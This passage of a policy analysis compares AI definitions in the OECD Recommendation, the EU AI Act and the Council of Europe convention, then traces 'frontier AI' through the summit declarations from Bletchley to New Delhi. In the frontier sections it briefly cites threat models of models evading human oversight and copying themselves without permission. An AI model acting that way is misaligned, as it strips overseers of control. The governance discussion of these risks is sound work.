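Governments therefore risked little by accepting a broad definition. Even if a welfare office's simple eligibility program counts as AI, the government faces no fine, inspection or lawsuit under the Recommendation. This probably explains why the United States could join the OECD's 2023 consensus on a definition that arguably includes systems based on hand-written rules, a year after asking the EU to exclude such systems from a law with penalties. By December 2023 the Recommendation had 46 adherents, according to an OECD report to ministers (2024). They were the OECD's 38 members and eight other states,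 including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore.

The definition had most of its effect through other bodies that copied it. The same report lists the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI among the texts that adopted the 2023 version. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 policy, standards and technical documents, and found that most definitions in regulations and standards derive from the OECD's work. This gave countries a shared vocabulary but also spread the ambiguities in the original.

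One such ambiguity is the boundary between an AI system and the model inside it. The Recommendation defines the system but not the model, and Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models. The boundary matters when the developer of a model and the company that builds a product on it have different duties. In 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, which changed the system, but the personal data may have remained in the model.

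The word "infers" became more important when lawmakers copied the definition into binding laws, where it can determine whether a company has any duties at all. The vague boundary it draws had mattered little in the OECD's Recommendation, because no duty there was strict enough for anybody to fight over.

### Four systems under both definitions

The table applies both versions of the definition to four systems, from a household device to a chatbot's underlying model. The results for the 2023 version reflect the OECD's guidance.

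| System | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Probably yes, if read literally | Probably no |
| Hand-written benefits rule | Yes | Uncertain, but probably no for a single fixed rule |
| Logistic-regression credit score | Yes | Yes on the OECD's reading, but disputed |
| Large language model | Probably yes | Yes |

A simple thermostat turns on the heating when a room is colder than 19 degrees. Several elements of the 2019 definition fit it: it is a machine, a person set its objective, and it arguably decides when to heat a real room. The OECD is very unlikely to have meant to include it, but the wording did not clearly exclude it. The 2023 definition also requires a system to infer how to generate its output. The thermostat only compares two numbers in a way the manufacturer fixed, so it probably falls outside. This is not certain, because the OECD accepts that people can build models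 by hand, and someone could argue that the comparison is a very small model. A thermostat that learns when a family gets up and adjusts its schedule would meet both definitions and would also be adaptive.

A program that pays a parent 200 euros a month if the household earns less than 1,500 makes a decision that affects people, which was enough to meet the OECD's 2019 definition. The OECD's guidance leaves unclear whether the program meets the 2023 version. The guidance counts rules as a form of input, includes systems built from human knowledge, and gives "If the traffic light is red, stop" as an example of a rule with an implicit objective. But a program that checks one condition does not work out anything its author had not already specified.

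*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), a guide to the EU law, interprets the same phrase using the example of software that decides asylum claims. The guide does not count the software as AI if it applies human-written rules directly to each case, but does if it uses logic to infer how to decide, even though it has learned nothing from data. On that reading, the simple benefits rule is outside the definition, while a program that reasons through hundreds of provisions to work out which apply may be inside. The guide concedes that this can look like a fine distinction and that courts will have to settle it.

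A logistic regression adds up weighted facts about an applicant and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a bank's formula for the chance of default is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is −2, plus 0.8 for each late payment, minus 0.3 for each thousand euros of monthly income. An applicant who earns 4,000 euros a month and has paid late twice has a z of −1.6 and a 17 per cent chance of default. With no late payments, the chance falls to 4 per cent. The output is a prediction, so the 2019 definition covers the formula. The 2023 definition covers it too if a computer found the three numbers by fitting the formula to records of past borrowers, because the bank then derived its model from data.

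But suppose a loan officer had picked the same three numbers from experience. Both programs would give each applicant the same score, yet the officer's version derives nothing from data, so, like the benefits rule, it may or may not count as an AI system. Whether a program meets the 2023 definition can therefore depend on how people made it, whereas the Geneva group's test for weapons is based on what a system can do. There is some reason to consider how a program was made, because numbers fitted to old records can reproduce past discrimination that nobody at the bank chose or noticed. However, a loan officer can be prejudiced too, and a rejected applicant needs an explanation in either case.

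Language models are the easiest case under the 2023 wording because they have implicit objectives, infer their output and produce content. A model still qualifies if its developer freezes it before release so that it no longer adapts. The 2019 wording fit language models less easily. To apply it, a reader had to accept that an essay is a prediction, because the model generates it by predicting one fragment of text after another, and that the training goal counts as a human-defined objective.

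### Whether "infers" separates AI from other software

*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) sets out the main objection in detail, discussing the EU's version of the definition, which uses the same phrase about inference. Conventional software also runs on machines, serves objectives and produces decisions, so inference is the only part of the definition that can distinguish AI from ordinary programs. EU law does not specify how much inference a system needs.

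Poretschkin grades systems by how far data shape the way they turn inputs into outputs:

- At level 0, people specify everything, as with the fixed benefits rule.
- At level 1, people choose the formula and data supply the numbers, as in logistic regression.
- At level 2, data also select among options that people listed, such as which facts about an applicant to use.
- At level 3, data build the structure itself, as when a program learns a decision tree and works out which questions to ask in which order.
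- At level 4, data also determine how the system represents its input, as in large language models.

Systems at levels 3 and 4 clearly infer, and those at level 0 do not. Poretschkin finds that a reasonable reader could decide either way on whether logistic regression infers, which matters because many lenders use the method. The scale also leaves out systems that reason from human-written logic, so it does not resolve the harder versions of the benefits and asylum examples.

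Real credit scoring involves more than a single formula. One scorecard in the paper subtracts 4 points for a monthly income of up to 3,000 and 29 points for having been 30 to 59 days late at least twice. Before running a regression, a bank has to divide incomes into bands. Either experts or software using data can choose the bands. Poretschkin concludes that one has to examine the whole process, and that the experts' involvement can significantly change how much inference takes place. A bank could perhaps avoid a law by having its staff set the bands by hand, but this would not necessarily make the scores fairer.

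Some other definitions of AI are also too broad. *How VADER is your AI?* (2024), which scores proposed definitions on their suitability for regulation, warns that some would cover work in mathematics, statistics and engineering.

The OECD does not really dispute that its definition has an unclear boundary. It says the definition is deliberately inclusive, and that anyone who applies it in a particular context may need further criteria to narrow it. It adds that a simple system can still carry risks, though its safety may be easier to show. On this view, a law on lending could cover only systems that help decide who gets a loan, and whether a thermostat is AI would not matter. Renda and Engler argue that a broad definition also has the advantage of leaving no AI technique out of scope. If a law covered only neural networks, a bank could switch to a regression and go on discriminating against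 the same people.

This works well for thermostats but less well for credit scores. A law limited to lending excludes the thermostat, but whether the bank has any duties for its regression still depends on the word "infers". A legislature could avoid the problem by regulating every automated credit score, whatever the method, or by listing the techniques that count and updating the list as they change. The OECD was writing for dozens of governments with different laws and didn't have a particular use in mind, so it left that choice to whoever copied its definition.

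## How European law used the OECD definition

The European Union first tried to define AI with a list of techniques. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Act covering software developed with any technique listed in an annex. The annex included machine learning, systems that reason from human-written knowledge, and a broad group of statistical, search and optimisation methods. The Commission could have updated the annex without a new law. Ordinary software often uses statistics and optimisation, so a haulage firm's program for finding the shortest delivery route would have counted as AI even if it did not learn from data.

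Unlike the OECD's Recommendation, the Act carries fines. It bans some uses of AI and treats others, including hiring and lending, as high-risk. Breaking the high-risk rules can cost a company 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Act imposes no duties on software outside the definition, or on most software inside it, because the duties depend mainly on use. The route planner would have counted as AI without being subject to any duties, which weakens the complaint that the 2021 definition was too broad.

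### From a list of techniques to "infers"

| Version | What the system is | Autonomy | What makes it AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | "software" | Not mentioned | A technique from the annex |
| Council, December 2022 | "a system" | "elements of autonomy" | It infers how to achieve objectives, using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "machine-based system" | "varying levels of autonomy" | It can generate outputs for explicit or implicit objectives |
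| Final Act, June 2024 | "machine-based system" | "varying levels of autonomy" | It infers from its input how to generate outputs |

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted a clearer line between AI and simpler software. It dropped the annex and the statistical and optimisation methods listed there, and moved the other two groups of techniques into the definition. It also required a system to infer how to achieve its objectives. The Council agreed on this text eleven months before the OECD added "infers" to its own definition, so the EU did not simply borrow the word.

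The European Parliament removed the references to techniques and inference from the definition and used wording then circulating at the OECD. Read alone, that wording might well have covered software that only checks whether a benefits applicant meets one income limit, although an introductory recital suggested a narrower meaning by referring to learning, reasoning and modelling.

The final Article 3(1) repeats, word for word, what the OECD's 2023 definition says about objectives, inference, outputs and environments. But the OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, as ways in which AI systems vary. The Act moved them into the definition, so a system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, while autonomy looks like a requirement. A recital explains autonomy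 as some degree of independence from human involvement.

The Act could therefore exclude a system that the OECD includes, but the difference is tiny in practice because the Commission's guidance treats a program as autonomous enough if a person types in the data and the program then produces the output by itself. The same recital matters more for simple software because it excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. This almost certainly puts the one-condition benefits program outside the Act.

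### The Commission's 2025 guidelines

The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it four days later. It issued the formal version in July as *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The Commission says the guidelines are not binding and that it will update them as new cases arise. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems* explains that they contain no exhaustive list of AI systems, so companies have to assess each system on its own characteristics.

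The guidelines do describe four kinds of software that fall outside the definition:

- programs that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, such as a model that replaces a slow part of a physics simulation;
- basic data processing, such as sorting customers in a database or displaying sales figures;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by fixed rules;
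- very simple predictions, such as using the average of past prices as a forecast.

The Commission's chess example is hard to reconcile with the OECD's guidance, which counts Deep Blue as AI even though it worked broadly as the Commission describes. The two organisations use the same words about inference but seem to apply them differently.

Regression is a bigger problem, because banks and recruiters use it to make decisions about people. The guidelines name linear and logistic regression when they discuss optimisation. They say such models can infer, but exclude them for not going beyond "basic data processing". This may exclude only software that helps run established calculations faster. On a broader reading, a credit score that uses logistic regression is not AI, which would be strange because the Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses.

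Critics object that the guidelines reopened a settled question, because the legislators had replaced the list of techniques with a test of inference and the Commission went back to sorting software by technique. The criticism is fair on regression, since Article 3(1) gives no further reason to exclude a method that can infer, and the idea of going beyond basic data processing comes from the recital. But the legislators had never settled how much inference was enough, so the Commission had to address borderline cases. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

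The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act would have postponed the high-risk rules but left the definition of an AI system unchanged, and the 2026 talks on amending the Act were about other matters. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that negotiators had agreed on the new timeline before a round of talks broke down over how to regulate AI built into products such as medical devices and toys.

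### A treaty with the same definition

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It requires states to keep activities involving AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike the EU's AI Act, which regulates companies directly, the convention binds only the EU and the states that ratify it.

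Article 2 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) follows the OECD definition more closely than the AI Act does. It keeps the separate sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness, and its only notable change is that outputs "may" influence environments, where the OECD has "can". In the explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) gives harmonising terminology between countries as one reason for following the OECD. The report also distinguishes AI from software that follows rules written only by people, in almost the same words as the AI Act's recital. States may make the definition more precise in their own law, but "without limiting its scope".

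With this definition available, governments argued mainly about which users of AI the convention would cover.

### Whether companies are covered

The first drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention covered both public bodies and companies, and gave people affected by AI specific rights, such as human review of a decision. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, found that the July 2023 draft no longer covered companies directly or included those rights.

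The Council of Europe does not publish governments' positions in treaty negotiations, so it is hard to tell who asked for which change. The most detailed account is Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), which draws on interviews with people involved. The United States said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working for them. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and President Biden's executive order mostly bound federal agencies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty* adds Israel to the group.

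These governments wanted an opt-in, under which the convention would cover a country's companies only if its government chose to include them. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted the convention to cover companies by default and let governments opt out. The legal difference is small, since a government could leave its companies out either way. But the choice mattered more politically, because under the Commission's version a government would have had to announce publicly that it was exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

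Three American technology groups also lobbied the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, writing to ask him not to support binding duties for companies, according to SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*. They feared giving regulatory authority to an unelected European body. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reported that the talks had stalled by early 2024, and that the United States and its allies were threatening not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. Except for the United Kingdom, a Council of Europe member, these countries were observers without a vote, but they had influence because the Europeans wanted their signatures.

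Under the compromise, each state must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, the state must "address risks and impacts" in line with the convention's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to those companies or by "other appropriate measures".

Hoxtell describes this as a victory for the opt-in, which is mostly right, but a state that chooses other measures must still do something about companies. It cannot escape this duty through a reservation, and it must report to the other parties on what it has done within two years of joining. The duty's weakness is that the explanatory report accepts voluntary measures, so a government might rely on a code of conduct that employers are free to ignore. Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish clearly between the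 two options, and the choice would make little difference for a government that passes strict laws on companies.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, called the treaty text a "missed opportunity to lay down a strong and effective legal framework", according to CADE. It thought that leaving out companies contradicted the aim of a cross-sector treaty. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly recalled in its opinion on the draft that it had always wanted companies covered (PACE). It urged member states to apply the convention fully to companies when they ratified it, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Civil society groups argued that most of the risks come from AI that companies design and use.

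Campaigners also had less chance than governments to argue their case. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* cites a Euractiv report that civil society was shut out of the drafting at the request of the United States, which did not want countries' positions to become public.

Defenders of the compromise mainly argued that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. Hoxtell lists Germany, France, Spain and five other EU states among those that considered broad participation more important than an ambitious text. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, argued that the rules had to be binding but flexible enough for countries to adapt to their own law. This flexibility was less risky for people in the EU, where the AI Act would cover companies operating in the market anyway, than for people in countries without such a law.

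### National security and defence

The two sides swapped positions on national security. The United States wanted the convention to cover it, and the EU insisted on an exclusion. According to Hoxtell, American officials argued that if the treaty was to set a global standard, governments that respect human rights should not exempt their security services. They also saw coverage as a way to keep out countries such as China, which would have had to accept limits on those services to join.

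The EU's negotiating position came from the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded military uses but did not mention national security. Member states objected that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to them, and the final Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission then had no mandate to negotiate on national security in the convention. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* likewise attributed the convention's security exclusions to the Commission's effort to match the Act.

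A state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, but it may choose to. Matters of national defence are outside the convention altogether. That wording comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work.

The national security exclusion carries an understanding that the activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Hoxtell counts this wording as a success for civil society. It adds little legally, because those human rights duties apply anyway, but governments will find it harder to present the exclusion as permission to ignore them. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) still calls the exclusion a "blanket exemption", partly because it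 applies regardless of who carries out the activity. A private contractor analysing phone records for an intelligence service could therefore be exempt.

The exclusion is also broader than the AI Act's in one respect. The Act requires an exclusive purpose, while the convention requires only that an activity be "related to" protecting national security. The explanatory report narrows the exclusion, so the convention still covers dual-use systems insofar as they serve other purposes, and ordinary policing unless national security is at stake. Neither the Act nor the convention defines national security, so the government that wants to use the exemption will usually be the first to interpret the term.

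### Signatures without ratifications

The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in a copy from October 2026, lists 21 signatories but one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count toward the three. Even if the other four ratifications had arrived in December 2026, the convention could not have entered into force before April 2027.

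The European Parliament approved the EU's participation by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU signed on behalf of its 27 member states, so France and Germany are not listed separately. The other signatories are 15 Council of Europe members, including the United Kingdom, Norway and Ukraine, and five non-members: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

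Only three signatories have declared how they will deal with companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do the same through the AI Act and other EU law. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

The compromise over companies has so far won signatures from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but none of them has ratified the treaty. A state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but it does not yet have to follow the treaty. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. If none of the four ratifies, the Europeans will have weakened the text for countries that never joined. The looser wording could still help attract other countries, as it may have done with Uruguay.

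### One hiring tool, several users

Suppose a vendor trains a program on ten years of hiring records to rank job applicants by predicted performance. The program learns to mark down people with career gaps, which disadvantages many mothers. It is an AI system under both texts because it infers from data how to produce a ranking. The table shows how the rules differ depending on who uses the program, assuming that the convention and the Act's high-risk rules apply.

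| User | AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Private firm | High-risk duties for the vendor and the firm | The state must address the risks, but chooses how |
| Civilian ministry | High-risk duties for the vendor and the ministry | Applies directly |
| Intelligence agency | The agency's use is outside if it is exclusively for national security | The state need not apply it if the hiring relates to national security |

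If a private firm in the EU uses the program, the vendor must check the training data for bias, document how the program works and design it so that people can oversee it. The firm must assign a competent person to oversee the program and tell applicants that it is being used. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the program's role in the decision. These duties may begin before the program is on sale, because the Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The convention's research exemption has a similar limit, so the convention could cover a trial on real applicants if the trial might interfere with their rights.

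Under the convention, a firm's duties depend on how its government chooses to apply it. The explanatory report lists staff recruitment as a use of AI that could affect human rights. Norway has promised to apply the principles to companies, so a job applicant there could expect rules on discrimination and transparency. In a country that chose other measures, the government might only publish advice for employers. But if a firm used AI to recruit staff for a ministry under contract, the convention would apply directly.

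If an intelligence agency bought the program to choose analysts, the vendor would still have duties under the Act because it also sells the program to ordinary employers, so its checks might catch the bias. The agency would not have to tell applicants about the program or explain how the program ranked them, provided it used the program exclusively for national security. If the agency commissioned its own version, trained on its own records and used for nothing else, the developer would have no duties under the Act either.

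Whether hiring is a national security activity depends partly on the job. The case is strong for an analyst who will read secret intercepts, but much weaker for a cook in the agency's canteen. The cook could argue that the convention's exemption applies only insofar as national security is involved, and that the Act's exemption requires an exclusively security purpose. The agency would probably answer that anyone working in the building is a security risk. An applicant who lost that argument could still rely on existing human rights law, but would struggle to show discrimination without knowing that a program had ranked the applications.

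### What the shared definition settled

Because European law uses the OECD's words, a vendor selling a machine-learning hiring tool in Norway and France doesn't have to work out whether it counts as AI in one country but not the other. Governments can also compare their rules knowing that they are mostly discussing the same software.

Even this is uncertain for simpler programs. If the vendor replaced its model with a logistic regression, a broad reading of the Commission's guidelines would put the tool outside the AI Act. But the EU has promised to apply the convention to companies mainly through the Act, and under the convention's explanatory report, states may not narrow the definition. EU data protection and equality law would fill part of the gap, but the EU would have trouble explaining why a tool that produced biased rankings counted as AI under the convention and not under the law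 the EU uses to implement it.

The definition also did not determine who would have duties under the convention. The United States could accept a broad definition because the convention let it choose how to deal with its companies, and EU governments could accept it because their intelligence services were exempt. If the convention had fully covered both companies and intelligence services, the negotiators would have had much more reason to argue over the word "infers".

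## How "frontier AI" entered summit declarations

The OECD's definition of an AI system can cover a bank's credit-scoring system as well as the largest language model, so it is of little help to a government worried mainly about the largest models. "Frontier AI" refers to that smaller group. Companies and policy researchers brought the term into the debate in the summer of 2023, and 28 countries and the EU used it in the Bletchley Declaration that November. By February 2026 it had disappeared from the summits' government declarations, although California had by then written it into law with a numerical threshold.

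### The term before Bletchley

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave the fullest early definition of "frontier AI". It used the term for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

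A model qualified if it could have such dangerous abilities, because many of the precautions the paper proposed come before anyone has tested the model. The paper did not consider any model then in use that dangerous, but argued that regulators should assume the next generation might be.

The paper's definition left out narrow models, even dangerous ones. When researchers set one drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, it found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The paper suggested that more targeted laws would suit such programs better. It also acknowledged that its definition was too imprecise for regulation. Developers need to know before training whether the rules will apply, and nobody could reliably predict what a planned model would be able to do.

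In the same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body for frontier developers. According to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the body defined frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition excludes every released model, because a model becomes one of the existing models on release. That hardly mattered for choosing the body's members, but the definition would have been a strange basis for a summit about risk.

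### The two parts of the Bletchley description

In its introduction to the first summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the British government, which hosted the event, changed "exceed" to "match or exceed" in the definition of frontier AI. The definition then included the best models already on sale. The government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* named the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard.

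The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that could perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Between dashes, the governments added "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm".

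Before the summit, Britain said it wanted to discuss some narrow systems because nobody could be sure how general the riskiest future AI would be, and because a general model might use a narrow one as a tool. For example, a chatbot that knows little about proteins could pass a user's request to a program that designs them. The British discussion paper left out narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because they cannot perform as wide a variety of tasks as general models. Under the Declaration, however, a protein-design program could count as frontier AI if it was dangerous enough.

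The second part has hardly any limits, though. Face-recognition software can cause harm if it leads the police to arrest the wrong person, so whether it counts as "frontier" AI depends on the word "relevant", which the Declaration does not explain. The requirement to match today's best models probably applies only to the general-purpose part, because it would be hard to say what it means for a protein program to match a chatbot.

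### Why governments could sign a moving standard

Because the definition relied on a comparison with "today's most advanced models", the negotiators did not need to agree on a test or a numerical threshold, and no government had to concede that a particular company's model was dangerous. Most of the countries had no company close to the frontier, so the description applied only to companies in other countries. The United States and China, which did have such companies, both joined.

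The duties were also mild. Governments resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, and to support a network of scientific research on its safety. They gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but set no deadline or penalty. Each country could classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

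The standard is much harder to apply. Suppose a company releases the world's best model in 2024, and testers find that it can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Two years later, twenty models are better. If the standard rises with the technology, the old model no longer counts as frontier AI, although it is just as dangerous as before and anyone may be able to download it. If "today's" means November 2023, the old model still counts, but so does every later model that matches the best of that month, including many that are now ordinary.

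The British preparations better fit the reading in which the frontier moves as models improve, since the government said it was working out where the frontier was and where it might advance to. Even under that reading, somebody has to decide what "match" means when one model is better at programming and another at biology. The governments could leave this open because none of their promises depended on whether a particular model counted as frontier AI.

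### "Advanced AI systems" in the Hiroshima code

The G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, published a voluntary code for developers two days before the Bletchley summit. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) covers "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models and generative systems, and then shortens this to "advanced AI systems". It provides no clearer test than the Bletchley text for which systems qualify, and it does not even specify which existing models developers should compare their own with.

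The summit and the G7 code differ mainly in the risks they cover. The British government wanted the summit to focus on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over AI. It thought other international forums could deal better with bias, misinformation and job losses. The G7 put both kinds of risk in one list, which runs from chemical weapons and models that copy themselves to discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a company that follows the code has to consider both.

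The Hiroshima code is also more specific than the Declaration about what developers should do. Under the code, they should test systems before release, protect them from theft, publish their limitations and, where feasible, label AI-generated content. The G7 could ask for these measures partly because the code was only guidance and governments could implement it in different ways.

### Companies and governments at Seoul

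The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced separate texts for companies and governments. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024). The commitments' definition of frontier AI kept the phrase "match or exceed" but left out narrow systems, so a company could sign without promising anything about a specialised biology model.

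The companies made the strictest promise in any of the summit texts. Each would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. But each company chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so it could keep the promise by setting them too high to ever stop a model.

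The pledge had some publicly visible effect, since the companies undertook to publish their safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, reports that four more companies later joined the pledge and that twelve companies have published such policies.

The governments promised much less than the companies. In the leaders' declaration, included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU only "note" the companies' commitments. They also treat safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, so safety was already losing the central place it had at Bletchley.

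Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further the next day, planning to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. For example, they said a model might cross such a threshold if it could meaningfully help a non-state group obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, such as by copying itself without permission.

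Risk thresholds would have addressed the main weakness of the Bletchley description, because a model that helps people make a virus would stay above the threshold however many better models came out later. But the ministers agreed only to look for thresholds, and they did not define the frontier models to which the thresholds would apply. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the session but did not join the statement. Neither of the next two summit declarations contains a risk threshold.

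### How Paris and New Delhi changed the vocabulary

The summits' names changed along with their texts. Britain had hosted an AI Safety Summit, but France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India held an AI Impact Summit a year later.

| Text | Main term | What it mostly asks for | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | "advanced AI systems" | Testing, reporting and security by developers | The G7, as guidance for organisations |
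| Bletchley, November 2023 | "frontier" AI | Cooperation on risks and safety research | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "frontier AI models or systems" | Work towards thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | "inclusive and sustainable" AI | Wider access, sustainability and cooperation | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, without the United States or the United Kingdom |
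| New Delhi, February 2026 | "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | Voluntary measures, access and adoption | 87 countries and two organisations on the published list, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia |

The Paris statement still commended the first two summits for their work on safety and listed "safe" among the qualities AI should have, but it did not use the word "frontier". Business Standard (2025) describes the summit's approach as "human-centric, rights-based, and ethical", with particular attention to inequality and support for developing countries. The text covers only civilian AI, according to a note in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025).

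The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement. A British government spokesperson said it did not offer enough practical clarity on global governance or deal sufficiently with the harder questions about national security. The United States did not publish a detailed objection to the wording, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

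A year later both governments joined the New Delhi declaration. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the version published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never "safety" or "frontier". The passage closest to Bletchley's concerns, under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. It replaces the earlier promise to understand catastrophic risks with an observation that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important.

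MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) connects the American signature to these features. Britain's decision to sign is harder to reconcile with the reasons it gave in Paris, because the New Delhi text contains no more on global governance than the Paris text and does not mention national security. Those reasons were probably not the whole explanation, and Britain made the same choice as the United States both times.

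This wording was largely settled before the New Delhi summit. A draft dated 10 February, which EU member states received as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text. Broad support was easy to get for a declaration that, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), "did not include any concrete commitments". Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 supporting countries and organisations.

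The term "frontier" remained in New Delhi only in a separate company pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (also covered in Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). According to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), companies promised to improve understanding of how people use AI and to evaluate models in more languages. Both are useful, especially for people who don't speak English. But "frontier" here refers to the companies' market position, and the pledge doesn't include the Seoul promise to stop a model that is too dangerous.

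### Was the frontier too narrow a subject?

The change of vocabulary followed criticism that had begun before Bletchley. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls for the first summit to look beyond frontier AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches AI's effects on society, accepted that "frontier AI" could be convenient shorthand. But it warned that defining the term mainly by extreme risks would exclude all existing AI systems from international governance, although some were already doing significant harm.

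The warning is a fair criticism of the definition that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, since they thought no existing model was dangerous enough to qualify. It fits the Bletchley Declaration less well, because "match or exceed" covered the best models of the day and the governments also mentioned bias, privacy and the use of AI in housing and employment. Most of their specific plans, however, were for frontier risks. For someone wrongly refused a benefit by a simple program, the Declaration contained only a statement that such issues were important.

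The complaint is also about who shapes the rules. If negotiations focus on a handful of models, the few companies that build them become the main experts on the subject. The British government also invited only about 100 participants to Bletchley. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that companies could capture the regulator, and that licensing frontier developers could concentrate power in the licensed firms.

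Defenders of the narrow focus reply that the most capable models pose distinct problems. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, argued that these models can behave in unexpected ways, that such behavior will become more dangerous as the models improve, and that governments could focus one summit on them without neglecting other AI. Strict duties are also easier to accept when they apply only to a narrow class of models. Unlike a university laboratory, a company that spends hundreds of millions on training can afford outside testers, a security team and a long risk assessment for every model.

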